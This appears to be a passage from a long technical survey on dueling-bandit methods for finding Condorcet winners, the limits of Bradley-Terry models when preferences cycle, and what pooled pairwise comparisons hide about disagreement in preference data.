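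In most cases, though, they expect the winner to be the best opponent, because a duel between two losing items has regret from both and winners tend to win by wide margins. If the winner beats two items with probability 0.7, one would have to beat the other with probability nearly 0.8 to be a better opponent for it than the winner. In a matrix of six ranking methods for a search engine of scientific papers, the winner was the best opponent for every item. In data for 16 web search rankers it sometimes wasn't, but the average difference in regret was below 1.2%.

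The difference can still be large when the losers beat each other decisively. In another example from the paper, the winner beats three items with probability 0.6, while each of those three beats the next in a cycle with probability 0.9. Testing each item against the one most likely to beat it reduces the minimum regret by a factor of nine.

The paper's algorithm, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), adds up the evidence against each item as in the inequality above and keeps testing the items that could still be the winner. One version compares them with the current favourite. Another estimates which opponent would rule out each item with the least regret, which requires a small number of duels between all pairs. This version was the first algorithm whose regret matched the lower bound, including the constant factor.

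### Proving which item is best

Sometimes the duels take place before anyone uses the result, as when a team pays annotators to compare several designs and then adopts one. The algorithm then has to stop and name the Condorcet winner after as few duels as possible, with at most a given probability of error. Every duel counts equally, so a duel between two losing items carries no extra penalty. This removes one of the two reasons for preferring the winner as an opponent.

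There are two ways to prove that w is the winner. Direct verification shows that w beats every other item, which takes on the order of

ln(1/error) × Σ 1/gap(w,i)²

duels. The alternative is to show that each of the other items loses to something. If we already knew each item's strongest opponent, meaning the one that beats it by the largest gap, the sum would contain those gaps instead. In the three-item example, direct verification costs about 10,006 × ln(1/error), and the alternative costs 12.5 × ln(1/error). But the algorithm doesn't know who the strongest opponents are, and finding them also takes duels.

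*Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, MidSearch, that needs as many comparisons as direct verification, up to logarithmic factors. MidSearch searches for an opponent that a typical remaining item does badly against, compares all the remaining items with it, and drops the half that do worse. The Condorcet winner survives because it doesn't lose to any opponent. In a test with 32 items, designed so that a near-tied rival looked stronger than the winner, uniform sampling found the winner in 99 of 300 runs. MidSearch nearly always found the winner, even with 1,024 items, using a budget proportional to the sum above.

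Maiti and colleagues call this near-optimal because they compare it with a lower bound that contains the same sum. The three-item example shows that such a bound can hold only as a worst case over matrices with the same gaps between the winner and the other items. Saad and colleagues cite a bound that applies to each matrix, from *Identification of the Generalized Condorcet Winner in Multi-dueling Bandits* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021). Its sum uses the gap between each losing item and that item's strongest opponent. The two sums are the same if the winner is every other item's strongest opponent, which strong stochastic transitivity guarantees.

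Karnin's *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems* (2016) had already come close to this smaller bound when the allowed error rate is tiny. Its method first explores to find a likely winner and then verifies that answer. Only the verification has to be repeated until the error rate is low enough, so it accounts for most of the comparisons when the allowed rate is very small. According to Saad and colleagues, however, the bound for the exploration phase contains a term for every pair of items. With many items and an ordinary error rate, the exploration part can be much larger than the rest of the bound.

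### The cost of search and the cost of certification

Saad and colleagues work out how many duels the search for strong opponents requires. Suppose an item loses to s of the K items by a gap of at least g. A randomly chosen opponent is one of these with probability s/K, so we need to try about K/s opponents, and recognising a gap of size g takes about 1/g² duels. Finding a strong opponent therefore takes about K/(s g²) duels.

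The algorithm can look for a different level of opponent for each item. Let s(i) be the number of opponents that would be good enough for item i, and let g(i) be the smallest gap by which any of them beats it. The two costs are then

search = Σ K/(s(i) g(i)²) + ln(1/error) × max K/(s(i) g(i)²),

certification = ln(1/error) × Σ 1/g(i)²,

where the sums and the maximum run over the losing items. Certification means dueling each item with its chosen opponent until we are confident that it loses. Saad and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs, up to a constant and logarithmic factors, no more than the cheaper of direct verification and search plus certification, with the best choice of s(i) for every item. It doesn't need to know that choice in advance.

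Suppose the winner beats each of 99 other items with probability 0.55, and each of these loses to s of the others with probability 0.90. All other pairs are close to even. With an allowed error of 5%, the formulas give the following numbers of duels, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Strong opponents per item | Direct verification | Karnin's bound | Search | Certification | Search plus certification |
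|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118,600 | 102,700 | 63,700 | 1,900 | 65,600 |
| 5 | 118,600 | 102,700 | 12,700 | 1,900 | 14,600 |
| 10 | 118,600 | 102,700 | 6,400 | 1,900 | 8,200 |

Search takes many more comparisons than certification here, and it needs fewer as strong opponents become more common. The other two bounds don't change, because neither depends on how many strong opponents an item has.

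Accepting an opponent that is easy to find often takes fewer duels than searching for the strongest one. Suppose each losing item has one opponent that beats it with probability 0.90 and 20 that beat it with probability 0.70. Looking for the strongest opponent takes 65,600 duels in total, as in the first row. Accepting any of the 21 raises the number of duels needed for certification from 1,900 to 7,400 but reduces the total to 19,600. Searching for the strongest opponent takes fewer duels only if the allowed error is below about one in 10¹⁶, because the number of certification duels grows faster than the number of search duels as the allowed error shrinks.

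### Eliminating items without knowing their best opponents

The algorithm starts with all K items and a tentative budget, which it divides equally among rounds. In each round, it shares the budget among the remaining items and scores each one as follows:

1. It spends a quarter of the item's share searching for a strong opponent among all K items, including those it has already dropped. The search repeatedly discards the opponents that seem easiest to beat.
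2. It spends another quarter on new duels with the opponent it found, which give an estimate of the gap.
3. It spends the other half estimating how the item does against its harder opponents among the remaining items. Specifically, it looks for a value between the lowest eighth and the lowest quarter of the item's gaps.
4. It adds the results of steps 2 and 3, counting the first as zero if it is positive.

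The algorithm then drops the lowest-scoring eighth of the items and starts another round, until only one is left.

Step 2 uses new duels because an opponent can look strong in the search by luck. Step 3 is needed when the winner is nearly tied with some item, because the strong-opponent part of the winner's score is then close to zero, and an item for which the search failed could score about the same. In any pair that isn't tied, one of the two items loses, so at least a quarter of the remaining items must lose to many of the others. Their low scores in step 3 separate them from the winner, which has no losses.

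At the end, the algorithm stops if either the item at the elimination threshold had a clearly negative score in every round or the last remaining item clearly beats each of the others in direct duels. Otherwise, it doubles the budget and starts again. The first test uses duels between losing items, and the second keeps the total number of duels within logarithmic factors of what direct verification needs.

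### Why the search is unavoidable

Saad and colleagues prove two lower bounds. The first shows that certification can't be avoided. Any algorithm that meets the error limit on all matrices with a Condorcet winner needs, on average, at least

¼ × ln(1/(4 × error)) × Σ 1/g(i)²

duels, where g(i) is now the gap between item i and its strongest opponent.

The second result shows that an algorithm must also use duels to search. In any matrix without ties, we can shuffle each losing item's gaps among the opponents that beat it. Each item keeps the same set of gaps, but the algorithm isn't told in advance which opponent has which gap. For at least one arrangement, the number of duels reaches roughly the search term in the formula with a probability at least as large as the allowed error. This bound applies to the hardest arrangement, so an algorithm that guesses well could use fewer duels on a particular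 matrix. The shuffle doesn't change which items beat which, so the result still holds if we know that the items have a total order.

These bounds explain an apparent conflict with Karnin's result, which has no search term that grows with ln(1/error). Karnin bounds the average number of duels, while Saad and colleagues bound the number in all but a small fraction of runs, equal to the allowed error. The average can stay low even if the search occasionally fails and the run takes much longer. A bound on nearly every run requires the search to succeed nearly every time, including for the item whose strong opponents are hardest to find. The two kinds of bound can differ by a factor as large as K.

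### Numerical experiments

Saad and colleagues compare their algorithm with MidSearch and Karnin's method on simulated duels. In their main tests, the winner beats every other item by at least a fixed gap. Among the remaining items, a fraction of the pairs have a larger gap and the rest are tied.

In one matrix of 128 items, the winner has a gap of 0.05, and 20% of the other pairs have gaps of 0.3. With an allowed error of 10%, the median number of duels over ten runs was 1.95 million for the new algorithm, 4.00 million for Karnin's method and 8.42 million for MidSearch. All three found the winner in every run. The researchers had tuned one constant for each method on this matrix and kept those constants for the other tests.

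With 64 items, the new algorithm needed fewer duels than MidSearch at every size of informative gap tested, but Karnin's method became competitive when those gaps were large. As the number of items rose from 100 to 900, the number of duels needed grew much faster for Karnin's method than for the new algorithm. Both results agree with the theory.

The formulas are less useful for predicting the actual number of duels. For the 128-item matrix, they give about 117,000 duels for direct verification and 18,000 for search plus certification, but MidSearch needed about 70 times its predicted number and the new algorithm about 110 times. The theory leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, including one logarithm to the sixth power, and these can matter as much as the choice of method.

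The new algorithm also used fewer duels than MidSearch in a test with the Bradley-Terry model. With 200 items and a margin of 0.05 between neighbours, it used about 840,000 duels on average, while MidSearch used about 5.3 million. Under Bradley-Terry, however, the winner is every item's strongest opponent, so duels between losing items offer no advantage in theory, and the difference probably comes from the practical details of the two algorithms. None of these tests used human judges.

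### Borda and Copeland winners

Which duels are informative also depends on the target. Zoghi and colleagues note that finding a Borda winner, the item with the highest average probability of winning, requires no special method. Dueling each item against random opponents, as the ranking algorithm of Heckel and colleagues does, turns the task into an ordinary bandit problem.

In the three-item example, the Borda scores are 0.705 for item 1, 0.50 for item 3 and 0.295 for item 2. The head-to-head near-tie between items 1 and 2 hardly matters, and separating item 1 from item 3 takes on the order of 1/0.205², or about 24, duels per item, times a factor for confidence. The problem can also become harder when two items have nearly equal averages but one clearly beats the other head-to-head. Looking for a single strong opponent doesn't help, because an item's record against one opponent doesn't reveal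 its average against all of them.

A Copeland winner is the item that beats the most others. With this target, one clear loss no longer rules an item out. We have to show that it loses to more items than the leader does, which can mean settling close contests between items that aren't the best. Saad and colleagues report that an existing guarantee for finding a Copeland winner, applied to a matrix with a Condorcet winner, adds up 1/gap² over all opponents for each item and takes the largest total. In the example, this is about 10,006, the same as for direct verification.

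Regret also changes, because it now depends on how many opponents an item loses to instead of on the gaps. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) defines it as the average number of opponents that the two chosen items lose to, minus the number that a Copeland winner loses to, all divided by K − 1. If there are several Copeland winners, an algorithm needs to confirm only one of them, so the lower bound on regret uses the one that can be confirmed with the least regret. Two Copeland winners can also duel each other without regret, and this can be informative, unlike a duel of one item with itself.

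### When there may be no Condorcet winner

The most efficient methods for finding a Condorcet winner depend heavily on the assumption that one exists. In the three-item example, a few dozen duels can show that item 2 loses to item 3 and that item 3 loses to item 1. If a winner exists, it must be item 1. But we can't tell from these duels whether item 1 beats item 2.

If item 1 beat item 2 with probability 0.49 instead of 0.51, the preferences would form a cycle and there would be no Condorcet winner. The few dozen duels would look the same, and the algorithm would still name item 1. Telling the two cases apart with 95% confidence takes thousands of duels between items 1 and 2. Choosing informative opponents therefore saves duels partly because the algorithm doesn't check that a Condorcet winner exists.

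Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues (2021), in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in dueling bandits*, warn that algorithms can name a false winner in this way without anyone noticing. They study the combined task of testing whether a Condorcet winner exists and finding it if it does. They give a lower bound on the average number of duels this task requires and an algorithm that matches that bound up to logarithmic factors.

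Whether the check is worth the duels it takes depends on how we will use the answer. If item 1 loses to item 2 by a gap of only 0.01, choosing it does little harm, even though it isn't a Condorcet winner. But item 1 could lose to item 2 by a wide margin, and evidence that only rules out the other items would not reveal this. A modest number of direct duels between the named item and each of the others would detect large losses without settling every near-tie.

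## When no single set of scores fits the preferences

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. There is no Condorcet winner, and every ranking contradicts at least one majority. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the items equal scores. Each item wins 60% of its comparisons with one opponent and 40% with the other, so it wins half its comparisons overall, just as it would if all three were equally good.

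More data makes this fit more precise but does not correct its predictions. The standard error of a fitted margin is about 0.16 with 100 comparisons of each pair and about 0.016 with 10,000. The fitted margins converge to zero, so the model keeps predicting 0.5 for pairs whose true probability is 0.6.

*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) relates this limitation to the model's small number of free values. For a hundred items, the model has 99 free values and there are 4,950 preference probabilities. Replacing the logistic function with another curve doesn't help with cycles. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) estimates the curve from the data, but its predictions still depend only on the difference between two items' scores, so the higher-scoring item can never be the less likely winner.

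### How often people choose in cycles

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment and reanalyses its data. Tversky used five lotteries, each offering a slightly better chance of winning a slightly smaller prize than the one before. He expected people's choices to form a cycle. They would ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring lotteries and choose the bigger prize, but choose the better odds when comparing the first lottery with the last.

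Eighteen students took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices showed this pattern. These eight then chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. Tversky concluded that five of them violated weak stochastic transitivity, a condition that rules out cycles.

Later researchers disagreed about the number. A 1985 reanalysis corrected an error in Tversky's statistical test and found only one clear violation. Ranyard and colleagues count three with more accurate methods, and an analysis using Bayes factors found strong evidence against weak transitivity for six. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. But in four replications of the lottery experiment that Ranyard and colleagues review,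 Bayes factors gave strong evidence against weak transitivity for over 20% of participants.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate real cycles from noise. People usually take longer to choose when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when noise is most likely to reverse their choice. If noise caused most apparent cycles, those cycles should usually contain at least one slow choice.

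Alós-Ferrer and colleagues examined two existing collections of repeated lottery choices. On average, participants violated weak transitivity in 20.6% of the possible cycles in the first collection and 15.4% in the second. Every choice in the cycle was faster than the participant's median response time in 54% of the violations in the first collection and 90% in the second. The researchers also developed a stricter test, which counts a cycle as genuine only if no model combining transitive preferences with noise could explain the choices and response times. They concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations are genuine.

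In the most common pattern, people repeatedly gave up a little prize money for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a much larger prize, which brought them back to the lottery they started with. The second collection used a version of Tversky's lotteries, which he had designed to produce cycles. These rates show that some people choose in cycles, but because of that design they are a poor guide to how often cycles occur among coffees or written answers.

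### How noise and hard comparisons imitate cycles

Small samples often contain cycles that would disappear with more data. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds, and A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.55, which implies that A beats C with probability 0.60. If judges compare each pair 21 times, the three majorities form a cycle about one time in six. If the three items are equally good, a cycle appears one time in four for any odd number of comparisons per pair.

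Some pairs are also harder to compare than others. A and C may differ in many ways, while B resembles each of them closely enough to make its comparisons easy. A might then beat B, and B beat C, with probability 0.90 each, while A beats C with probability only 0.52. The true order is still A, B, C, but with 21 comparisons of each pair, C wins the majority against A about 43% of the time. When that happens, the results look like a cycle that includes strong preferences.

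*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from an experiment with snacks. KitKat beat M&M's in 84% of choices, and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks in 58%, but KitKat beat Fruit Snacks in only 61%. Bradley-Terry would predict 88% for the third figure, given the first two. The gap could arise because a chocolate bar and a fruit snack are hard to compare, or because participants have different tastes. Si finds that differences in taste fit these data better.

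In the models Si considers, difficulty moves a preference probability towards one half but never past it. Difficulty can therefore violate strong stochastic transitivity, which the Bradley-Terry model requires, but it can't produce a cycle that would remain with unlimited data.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues determine what a Bradley-Terry fit converges to when no set of scores reproduces the preferences. Let w(i,j) be the share of all comparisons that involve items i and j, and let q(i,j) be the model's prediction for the true preference probability p(i,j). With unlimited data, maximum likelihood chooses the scores that minimise

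Σ w(i,j) × KL(p(i,j), q(i,j)),

where the sum runs over all pairs and KL is the divergence introduced earlier. If the data contain prompts, the sum also runs over these. The result is the closest Bradley-Terry model to the true preferences, where an error on a pair counts in proportion to how often judges compared that pair. Errors on pairs that nobody compared don't count at all.

As before, the best-fitting scores give each item the right total number of wins. With unlimited data, this means that for every item i

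Σ w(i,j) q(i,j) = Σ w(i,j) p(i,j),

where the sums run over i's opponents. The model can still be wrong about which opponents those wins came from. Adding a cycle to the preferences leaves these totals unchanged if each item gains as many wins against one opponent as it loses against the other. The fitted scores then stay the same too.

Pukdee and colleagues used this fact to test the theory. They simulated preferences among 16 responses for each of 16 prompts, first from a Bradley-Terry model and then from the same model with up to 20 three-item cycles added per prompt. They trained a small neural network to predict the scores and averaged the results over five runs.

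| Comparisons | Preferences | Typical error in scores | Mean error in preference probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Bradley-Terry | 0.24 | 0.069 |
| 128 | Cycles added | 0.25 | 0.102 |
| 131,072 | Bradley-Terry | 0.10 | 0.028 |
| 131,072 | Cycles added | 0.07 | 0.066 |

The scores converged to the same target with and without cycles, but the error in the probabilities remained more than twice as large with cycles. That error was still falling slowly, from 0.072 at 32,768 comparisons to 0.066 at the end, so the model could reach a slightly lower error. The researchers chose the added cycles so that the best-fitting scores would not change. Other departures from the model can change the scores and even their order.

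### When the Bradley-Terry form is guaranteed

Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if the winning and losing responses in a dataset are independent given the prompt. All the preference probabilities can then be reproduced by scoring each response with the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of being drawn as a winner to its probability of being drawn as a loser.

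For example, suppose that for one prompt we draw winners and losers separately with these probabilities:

| Response | As winner | As loser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.92 |

A is the winner and B the loser with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the reverse happens with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. So when A and B appear together, A wins 71% of the time (0.15/0.21). The same calculation gives 71% for B against C and 86% for A against C, exactly as the scores predict.

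A developer can satisfy the condition by taking every winning response from a good generator and every losing response from a bad one. But the scores then measure the difference between the generators, and they reflect human preferences only if the choice of generators reflects them. A dataset violates the condition when each winning response is an edited version of the losing one, because the winner then depends on the loser. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong violations as a warning that the model may not fit.

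Winners and losers can be dependent even when a single set of scores fits the preferences. If judges compare three equally good items and never compare an item with itself, equal scores fit perfectly, but knowing that A won rules out A as the loser. Pukdee and colleagues prove only that whenever Bradley-Terry holds, some other dataset with the same preference probabilities has independent winners and losers. They add that testing for independence may be difficult when the responses are as complex as text.

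### A Condorcet winner in second place

The closest model can reverse the order of two items even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, while B beats C with probability 0.99. A is the Condorcet winner, and the majority preferences rank the items A, B, C.

| Item | Sum of win probabilities | Fitted score, all pairs equally common |
|---|---|---|
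| A | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.49 + 0.99 = 1.48 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50 | −0.75 |

The fit puts B first and predicts that A beats B only 33% of the time. When all pairs are equally common, the weights in the condition above cancel, so the sum of each item's predicted win probabilities equals the true sum. Dividing these sums by the number of opponents gives the Borda scores. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* points out that, for any strictly increasing curve, the model's scores put items in the same order as these predicted sums. A balanced Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks items by their true Borda scores, whether or not the model is right.

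If some pairs are compared more often than others, the ranking can change. The next table shows the result with unlimited data for the same preferences under different mixes of comparisons.

| Ratio of A–B, A–C and B–C comparisons | A's fitted margin over B | Predicted probability that A beats B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.69 | 0.33 | B |
| 1 : 1 : 100 | −2.02 | 0.12 | B |
| 1 : 100 : 1 | −1.02 | 0.26 | B |
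| 24 : 1 : 1 | 0 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 100 : 1 : 1 | 0.03 | 0.51 | A |

When judges compare A with B a hundred times as often as the other pairs, A ranks first, because a large error on that pair would now worsen the overall fit too much. The errors fall on the other pairs instead, and the fitted scores predict that B beats C 75% of the time.

In the three-item cycle, how often judges compare each pair determines the entire order. If they compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the fit ranks the items A, C, B. If they compare B with C ten times as often, it ranks them B, A, C. Many active methods keep returning to close pairs, so they can change the ranking as well as its precision.

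We can remove this dependence by weighting each pair equally in the fit, regardless of how often judges compared it, but this makes the estimates less precise. With 10,000 comparisons of A and B and 100 of each other pair, the reweighted fit relies heavily on the two small samples. Reweighting is also impossible for pairs that nobody compared. The reweighted fit gives the Borda order, so someone who wants the Condorcet winner needs a different method.

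### Which methods recover the majority order

A ranking method can succeed without the Bradley-Terry model, but it needs some assumption that links preference probabilities to the order. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this the minimum a learner must assume. In 2014, Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal worked out conditions under which several methods, given enough data, find a ranking that disagrees with the pairwise preferences as little as possible.

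Their result for Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood assumes only a condition they call low noise, that the winner of every pair has the higher Borda score. If all pairs count equally, the fit ranks items by Borda score, so under this condition it recovers the majority order. Ranking directly by Borda score works under the same condition. When there are no ties, strong stochastic transitivity guarantees the low-noise condition. The example above violates the low-noise condition because A beats B but has a lower Borda score.

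Another popular method, Rank Centrality, provably succeeds under the Bradley-Terry model itself. It is based on a walker who moves from item to item and is more likely to move to an opponent that often beats the current item. It ranks items by how much time the walker spends on them, so a win over a strong item counts for more than a win over a weak one.

The following matrix, in which each entry is the probability that the row's item wins, shows how the two methods can differ:

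| | A | B | C | D | Borda score | Walker's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 59% |
| **B** | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 13% |
| **C** | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 23% |
| **D** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 4% |

The majorities, the Borda scores and a balanced Bradley-Terry fit all give the order A, B, C, D. Rank Centrality puts C ahead of B because C often beats A. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that such a conflict can persist even when one item's Borda score exceeds the other's by a fixed amount. It also notes that Borda rankings become ambiguous when judges haven't compared every pair. An item compared only with weak ones can have a high win rate without being good.

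Rajkumar and Agarwal also proposed a method based on support vector machines that works under a weaker condition. The condition is that the opponents can be weighted so that the winner of every pair also has the higher weighted win rate. In the three-item example with the Condorcet winner, ignoring results against C is enough to produce the order A, B, C. The method has to learn the weights from the data, and no weights can make a ranking agree with a cycle.

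Ritesh Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Ariel Procaccia studied the problem in 2020 using axioms from voting theory. They found that maximum likelihood fits for a large class of models, including Thurstone's, have some desirable properties. For example, winning more comparisons against a rival doesn't hurt an item's position relative to that rival. But these fits don't always follow the majority, even when the majorities form a consistent order.

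### Testing for misfit and for cycles

Under Bradley-Terry, the log odds for each pair equal the difference between the two items' scores, so the log odds around any loop must add up to zero. In the cycle with probabilities of 0.6, each step contributes 0.41, and the total is 1.22. We need about 65 comparisons of each pair to have an 80% chance of detecting this departure from zero, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate.

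Showing that a cycle exists takes more data, because we have to establish the direction of all three preferences. With the same rates of detection and false alarm, it takes about 240 comparisons of each pair. Comparing every pair of 100 items that often would take nearly 1.2 million comparisons. Those items also form 161,700 sets of three, so the test needs a much stricter threshold to avoid finding cycles by chance, and that requires even more comparisons.

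Preferences can have a clear order even when no single set of scores fits them. In the example where B beats C with probability 0.99, the order is clear, but the log odds around the loop add up to 4.60, nearly four times as much as in the cycle. Misfit does show that the scores are unreliable as predictions, and it may be a reason to collect more comparisons.

Some psychologists prefer to test the triangle inequality, which requires

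p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1

for every three items. It holds whenever each choice comes from some consistent order, even if that order varies from one occasion to the next. The cycle with probabilities of 0.6 passes, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. A symmetric three-item cycle fails only if its probabilities exceed two thirds. According to Ranyard and colleagues, at least six of Tversky's eight participants gave answers that fit this condition well. The test therefore misses weak cycles, but a failure is harder to explain away.

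Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' method avoids assumptions about the form of the noise, but it requires response times and repeated answers to the same questions, and most preference datasets contain neither.

### Separating scores from cycles

HodgeRank, which Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim and colleagues published in 2011, measures how much of the data a single set of scores can explain. It starts with an estimate of the margin for each pair, such as the log odds, and finds the scores whose differences come closest to these estimates by least squares. Whatever remains circulates around loops in the comparison graph. For the example with the 0.99 preference, the calculation gives:

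| Pair | Log odds | Explained by scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.04 | −1.49 | 1.53 |
| B over C | 4.60 | 3.06 | 1.53 |
| C over A | −0.04 | −1.57 | 1.53 |

The remainder is the same for every step around the loop and accounts for one third of the sum of squared log odds. In the cycle with probabilities of 0.6, the scores are all zero and the remainder accounts for the whole sum. If we use gaps instead of log odds and have data on every pair, the HodgeRank scores give the Borda order.

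The computation is easy because it only requires solving a system of linear equations, but the data can cause problems. Log odds are infinite when one item wins every comparison in a pair, so we have to use gaps or adjust the counts. Noise also looks mostly cyclic when there are many items. If 100 items are equally good and judges compare every pair equally often, random error alone puts about 98% of the squared variation in the remainder, because only 99 of the 4,950 dimensions belong to the scores. A large remainder is therefore evidence of misfit only if it exceeds what noise would produce. If the compared pairs form a path or a star, we can't check for misfit this way because there are no loops.

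### Models with more than one score

To predict choices that form cycles, a model needs more than one number per item. One option is to add two further numbers, u and v, to each item's score:

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j) + u(i)v(j) − u(j)v(i)))).

The added term changes sign when we swap the items, so the two probabilities still sum to one. If we give A, B and C equal scores and space them evenly around a circle of radius 0.68, with u and v as coordinates, the model reproduces the cycle with probabilities of 0.6.

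For 100 items, this model has almost 300 free parameters, about three times as many as Bradley-Terry and far fewer than the 4,950 entries of the matrix. Adding coordinates lets the model fit more complicated patterns but requires more comparisons, spread over enough loops to reveal how the items interact. With too little data, the model will fit noise. The likelihood is also no longer convex, so fits from different starting points may differ. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* cites methods that estimate the whole preference matrix from partial data under other assumptions about its structure. Estimating every entry separately avoids these assumptions, but for 100 items it takes about 495,000 comparisons to get a standard error of 0.05 on each entry.

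Correctly predicting a cycle doesn't determine which item to choose. *Learning from Human Feedback* (Wu, 2024) studies two targets that exist even when preferences aren't transitive: the Borda winner and the von Neumann winner, which is a lottery over the items that beats or ties each item on average.

These targets can lead to different choices. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6, while C beats A with probability 0.9. C is the Borda winner, with an average win probability of 0.65. The von Neumann winner is a lottery that selects B with probability 2/3 and A and C with probability 1/6 each. B gets the most weight because it beats C and loses only narrowly to A. The lottery guarantees at least even odds against any opponent, while C loses to B 60% of the time. But someone who has to pick one item for everyone, or publish a ranking, may not be able to use a lottery.

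## What pooled answers hide about disagreement

Suppose customers in two towns compare the same three coffees. In Easton, half the people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In Weston, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B.

| | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|
| Split on any pair | 50-50 | 50-50 |
| A is the best of the three | 50% | 0% |
| B is the best of the three | 0% | 50% |
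| C is the best of the three | 50% | 50% |

Easton and Weston have the same preference matrix, so pooled pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish them, however many are collected. But B is nobody's favourite in Easton and the favourite of half the people in Weston. Asking each person once for their favourite of the three options shows this difference.

With three items, these two kinds of question even determine the share of people who hold each ranking. Anyone who prefers B to C either ranks B first or ranks the items A, B, C. The share with the ranking A, B, C is therefore the share who choose B over C minus the share who choose B from all three. This is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in Easton and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in Weston.

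With four items, we can no longer always work out from pooled answers how many people hold each ranking. Suppose half the people in one town rank the items A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C, while in another town half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Whichever items we offer, people's first choices split the same way in both towns. The towns differ only in that people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first town, but D to C in the second. We can learn this by asking the same people both questions and linking each person's two answers. A random identifier is enough to link them, so we don't need names.

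### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the input of the model trained on that answer. In Easton, the hidden context is which half of the town a customer belongs to. It can also be information that only the judge has, or a momentary error like those in Thurstone's model. Developers can create hidden context by merging data collected under different instructions. For example, annotators judged one part of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, for helpfulness and another part for harmlessness.

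In their main example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' comparisons. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If these customers make up 80% of the total, the pooled answers favour other content 80% of the time, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The pooled answers could show the same 80% if every customer found the grant information slightly less useful than other content and answered with some noise, but in that case no group would depend on the information.

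Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such data gives the Borda order, as in the previous section. To address this, they estimate a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. On HH-RLHF, this detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions. Penalising responses with widely spread scores also made the model much less likely to prefer jailbroken responses, which a chatbot gives after a user has tricked it into ignoring its safety training.

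Such a method has to infer the spread from patterns across many pairs. If a response only narrowly beats poor rivals and only narrowly loses to good ones, people probably judge it differently from one another, or inconsistently. Easton and Weston have no such pattern, so any method that uses only the pooled comparisons must treat the two towns alike.

### What an even split can mean

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a workshop paper, work out exactly what anonymous forced choices leave open about a single pair. They record a preference for one item as +1, for the other as −1, and for neither as 0. "Neither" covers ties, refusals and indecision. When the interface forces a choice, they assume that a person with no preference tosses a fair coin. Three numbers then describe the population:

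- μ is the average answer, which is twice the gap.
- τ is the variance between people's own average answers, which measures stable disagreement.
- α is the share of answers that would be "neither" if people could say so.

Forced choices determine μ, because the preference probability is (1 + μ)/2. The other two numbers can take any nonnegative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

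The limits follow from a bound on each person's average answer. If someone has no preference a fraction a of the time, their average answer lies between −(1 − a) and 1 − a. Averaging this bound over everyone gives the limit on α. Squaring a number between −1 and 1 can't increase its size, so the mean of people's squared average answers, μ² + τ, is at most 1 − α. The paper also constructs a population for every combination inside the limits, so forced choices alone can't narrow them further.

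An even split has three extreme explanations:

| Explanation | τ | α | Same answer when asked again | "Neither" when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies from moment to moment | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with fixed opinions | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

A clearer majority narrows the possible explanations, but often still leaves many. With a 70-30 split, μ is 0.4. Everyone might choose the favourite 70% of the time, 70% of people might always choose it and 30% never, or 40% might firmly prefer it while the other 60% don't care. With a 95-5 split, at most 10% of answers can come from indifference.

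It matters why people's answers disagree, because each explanation calls for a different response. Developers can average out noise, personalise the model for two camps, or ask more questions when people have no clear preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if two explanations produce the same forced choices, any rule that uses those choices to tell them apart has an error rate of at least 50% under one of the explanations.

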